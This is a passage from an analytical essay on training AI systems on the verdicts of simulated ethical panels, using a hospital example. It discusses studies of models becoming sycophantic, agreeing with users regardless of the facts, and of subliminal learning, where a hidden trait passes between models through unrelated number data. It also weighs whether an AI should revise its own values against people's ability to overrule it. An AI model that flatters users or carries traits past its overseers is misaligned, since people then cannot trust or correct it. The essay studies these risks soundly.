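The researchers also tested whether the copies had learned a particular ethical outlook or just general good behaviour. They asked each copy whether it would endorse 360 statements, such as a promise to follow moral rules even when breaking them would do less harm. A copy earned four points if its own theory ranked first among its four results, and four more if it ranked first among the copies on that theory. Random rankings would average five points out of eight.

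| Constitution | Trained on many kinds of harm | Trained on one kind |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 8 | 8 |
| Consequentialist | 8 | 7 |
| Deontological | 6 | 8 |
| Subordinate | 4 | 5 |

The best evidence is the contrast between the consequentialist and deontological copies. Training on answers about harassment or crime alone made models more consequentialist or more deontological in general, depending on which constitution had guided the rewriting. This is surprising because the answers could look alike. An early rewrite under the consequentialist constitution says that intentionally harming others "is never the right path", which a deontologist could also have written. The top row proves little because the untrained model already agreed with virtue ethics, and the subordinate copies did no better than chance.

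The study used one small model and a language model as judge, but it gives designers a reason to expect a panel's outlook to spread to other topics. If the hospital trains its system on a simulated physician's answers about dying patients, the system might also become more paternalistic about diet or surgery.

The group differences that Ali and colleagues measured did not spread in this way. The researchers detected no difference in emotional awareness between a model trained on women's toxicity ratings and one trained on men's. Training on toxicity alone did improve emotional awareness, almost as much as training on emotional awareness itself. But members of the same group often disagreed, so their ratings may not have reflected a single outlook that a model could extend to other subjects.

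A panel would usually be closer to such a group than to a single constitution. Del Pinal and colleagues warn that mixing answers from several theories could create an "ethical Frankenstein", a model with several half-formed outlooks and no predictable way of choosing between them in a new case, but they leave this problem for future work. The two ADEPT debates, for example, would give a trained system the same verdict on ventilators, but the first majority relied more on care and the sanctity of life, and the second more on legal duties and public trust. A system trained only on the verdict would have no indication of which reasons to apply to the next shortage.

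Training can also change behaviour that nobody was trying to change. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) fitted models to the opinions of 13 demographic groups and found that this also changed the models' sycophancy, their tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. The pattern of changes differed between groups. A hospital that tested only whether its system matched the panel's opinions would miss such changes, and a system that agreed with whatever frightened relatives believed could do a lot of harm.

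### Traits in unrelated data

Designers who want only a panellist's good judgement may not be able to get it by deleting the bad answers. If they deleted everything about slavery from a simulated Aristotle's answers and trained their system on the rest, the system might still pick up values they meant to remove, because models sometimes learn more from data than its subject suggests. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which models trained on outdated bird names sometimes answered as if they were living in the nineteenth century.

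In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, one model passes on a trait to another through data that doesn't mention the trait. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves wolves and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then train a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the lists. The student may start to name the wolf as its favourite animal, even though it never sees the instruction about wolves.

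Nief and colleagues found that this depends heavily on the training method. They used LoRA adapters, which change a model's weights from W₀ to

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank r limits how complex the correction BA can be, and α sets its overall strength. Before training, 8.9 per cent of the student's answers mentioned wolves. After training, 1 per cent did at rank 2, about 50 per cent at rank 32 and 10 per cent at rank 512. The effect peaked at other ranks for other animals and never appeared for dolphins. It disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights instead of using LoRA.

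The effect also depended on the text at the start of the conversation. At rank 32, the student mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of answers when the test opened with the standard instruction used in training, and in 13 per cent when it opened with no instruction. The effect appeared in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1.

Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an unstable way to transmit behaviour. They tested mostly preferences for animals, along with some for trees and bands, so their results don't show whether a model trained on a simulated Aristotle's remarks about friendship could pick up his attitude to slavery. The results also don't rule out a problem for the hospital, because Cloud and colleagues found strong, consistent effects when they trained models through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it does that training. Since the effect depends on the opening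 text, a test that begins differently from the hospital's real conversations could miss a trait that patients would encounter. Designers should test the distilled model with the exact instructions it will have in use, and with several others.

### Could a bad choice become permanent?

A hospital can replace a panel it dislikes, but the choice would be harder to undo if one panel's verdicts shaped a system that millions of people used. Developers might train later systems on that system's answers, so the panel's values would outlast the original system. People who had relied on it for years might come to share its views. A new panel drawn from them would then confirm the old one's verdicts, and few people would see anything to correct. These steps are all uncertain, but they could happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

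Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, worries that AIs could lock in twenty-first-century moral beliefs. The post isn't about panels, but one of its examples shows how much a single panel vote could decide. In population ethics, totalism judges a world by the total welfare of everyone in it. Critical-level theories count an extra life as good only if its welfare is above a certain level. A totalist's ideal world might contain vast numbers of people below that level, and a critical-level theorist would think it worse than an empty world. If a panel split 62 to 38 between the two views and a powerful system acted on the majority view forever, the minority might regard nearly everything the system did as a mistake.

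Defenders of panels have several replies, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Redrawing the panel many times would show the hospital how much the verdict depended on who happened to be drawn. The *Jury Learning* system does this by drawing 100 juries with the same make-up and reporting how many reach each verdict, and the method works in practice for ratings of online comments. If 62 per cent of the people on the designers' list favour telling the patient, about 18 per cent of randomly drawn panels of 100 will reach a two-thirds majority for it, and about 1 per cent won't reach a simple majority. But every panel is drawn from the same list, so if the list is mostly European men, the panels will be too.

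**Leaving out one group at a time** would show the hospital's designers that the verdict depends on the balance between the two traditions on its 70–30 panel. Support would rise from 62 to 80 per cent without the smaller tradition and fall to 20 per cent without the larger one. Nobody seems to have published this test for a simulated panel of notable people. ADEPT exchanged two personas once, and EigenBench added personas that favoured their own kind, but neither removed each group in turn.

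*Jury Learning* describes a related search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. If pₖ is the number of jurors from group k and pₖ* is the number on the altered jury, the program minimises

Σ(pₖ − pₖ*)²

while keeping the jury the same size and requiring the opposite result. On the hospital's panel, moving 20 seats to the second tradition would remove the majority for telling the patient, and moving nine the other way would create a two-thirds majority. This is easy to compute once the simulations exist, and it tells a critic much more than the vote alone. The researchers built the search but did not test whether it helps people judge a verdict.

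*Jury Learning* recommends telling the people affected who is on a jury and letting them try out other juries. It compares this to an American court procedure that lets lawyers challenge the removal of jurors on improper grounds. The proposal is untested. Zohny published ADEPT's code, personas and transcripts, so anyone can check his account of the debates or run them again. A list of names alone would reveal less, because it doesn't include the questions, the briefings or the model's leanings.

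Different bodies could choose separate panels. For example, a hospital association, a patients' group and a religious council could each choose 100 people, and the system could act only where all three panels agreed. *Jury Learning* comes closest to testing this, since its 16 moderators each designed a jury separately. But most of the moderators were white, all were under 35, and most had similar aims, so they were a poor substitute for rival institutions. Each panel would also need its own model, because if one model simulated all three, its own leanings could produce the agreement. When the panels disagreed, someone would still have to decide what the system did.

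The result should stay open to revision. Freedman's method of replacing jurors would let people revise it, though he tested the method only on simulated juries. Bentham's Bulldog wants the AI itself to revise its values when it encounters good arguments, and would refuse to hand over important decisions to an AI unwilling to do so. They argue for this condition but offer no experiment.

Letting an AI revise its own values can conflict with letting people revise them. The AI may correct a mistake that the panel and the public share, like the one Condorcet's contemporaries made about women. It may also reason its way to something terrible, and people would then need the power to overrule it. If only people can make changes, the system is easier to control but may keep errors they don't notice.

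The hospital should probably leave the decision with people for now, and they would need the panel's records as well as the finished model to make it. If the hospital keeps the questions, personas, votes and dissenting reasons, a later body can run the panel again with other members and see what changes. Without those records, developers could still retrain the system, but they couldn't tell which of its behaviors came from the panel.
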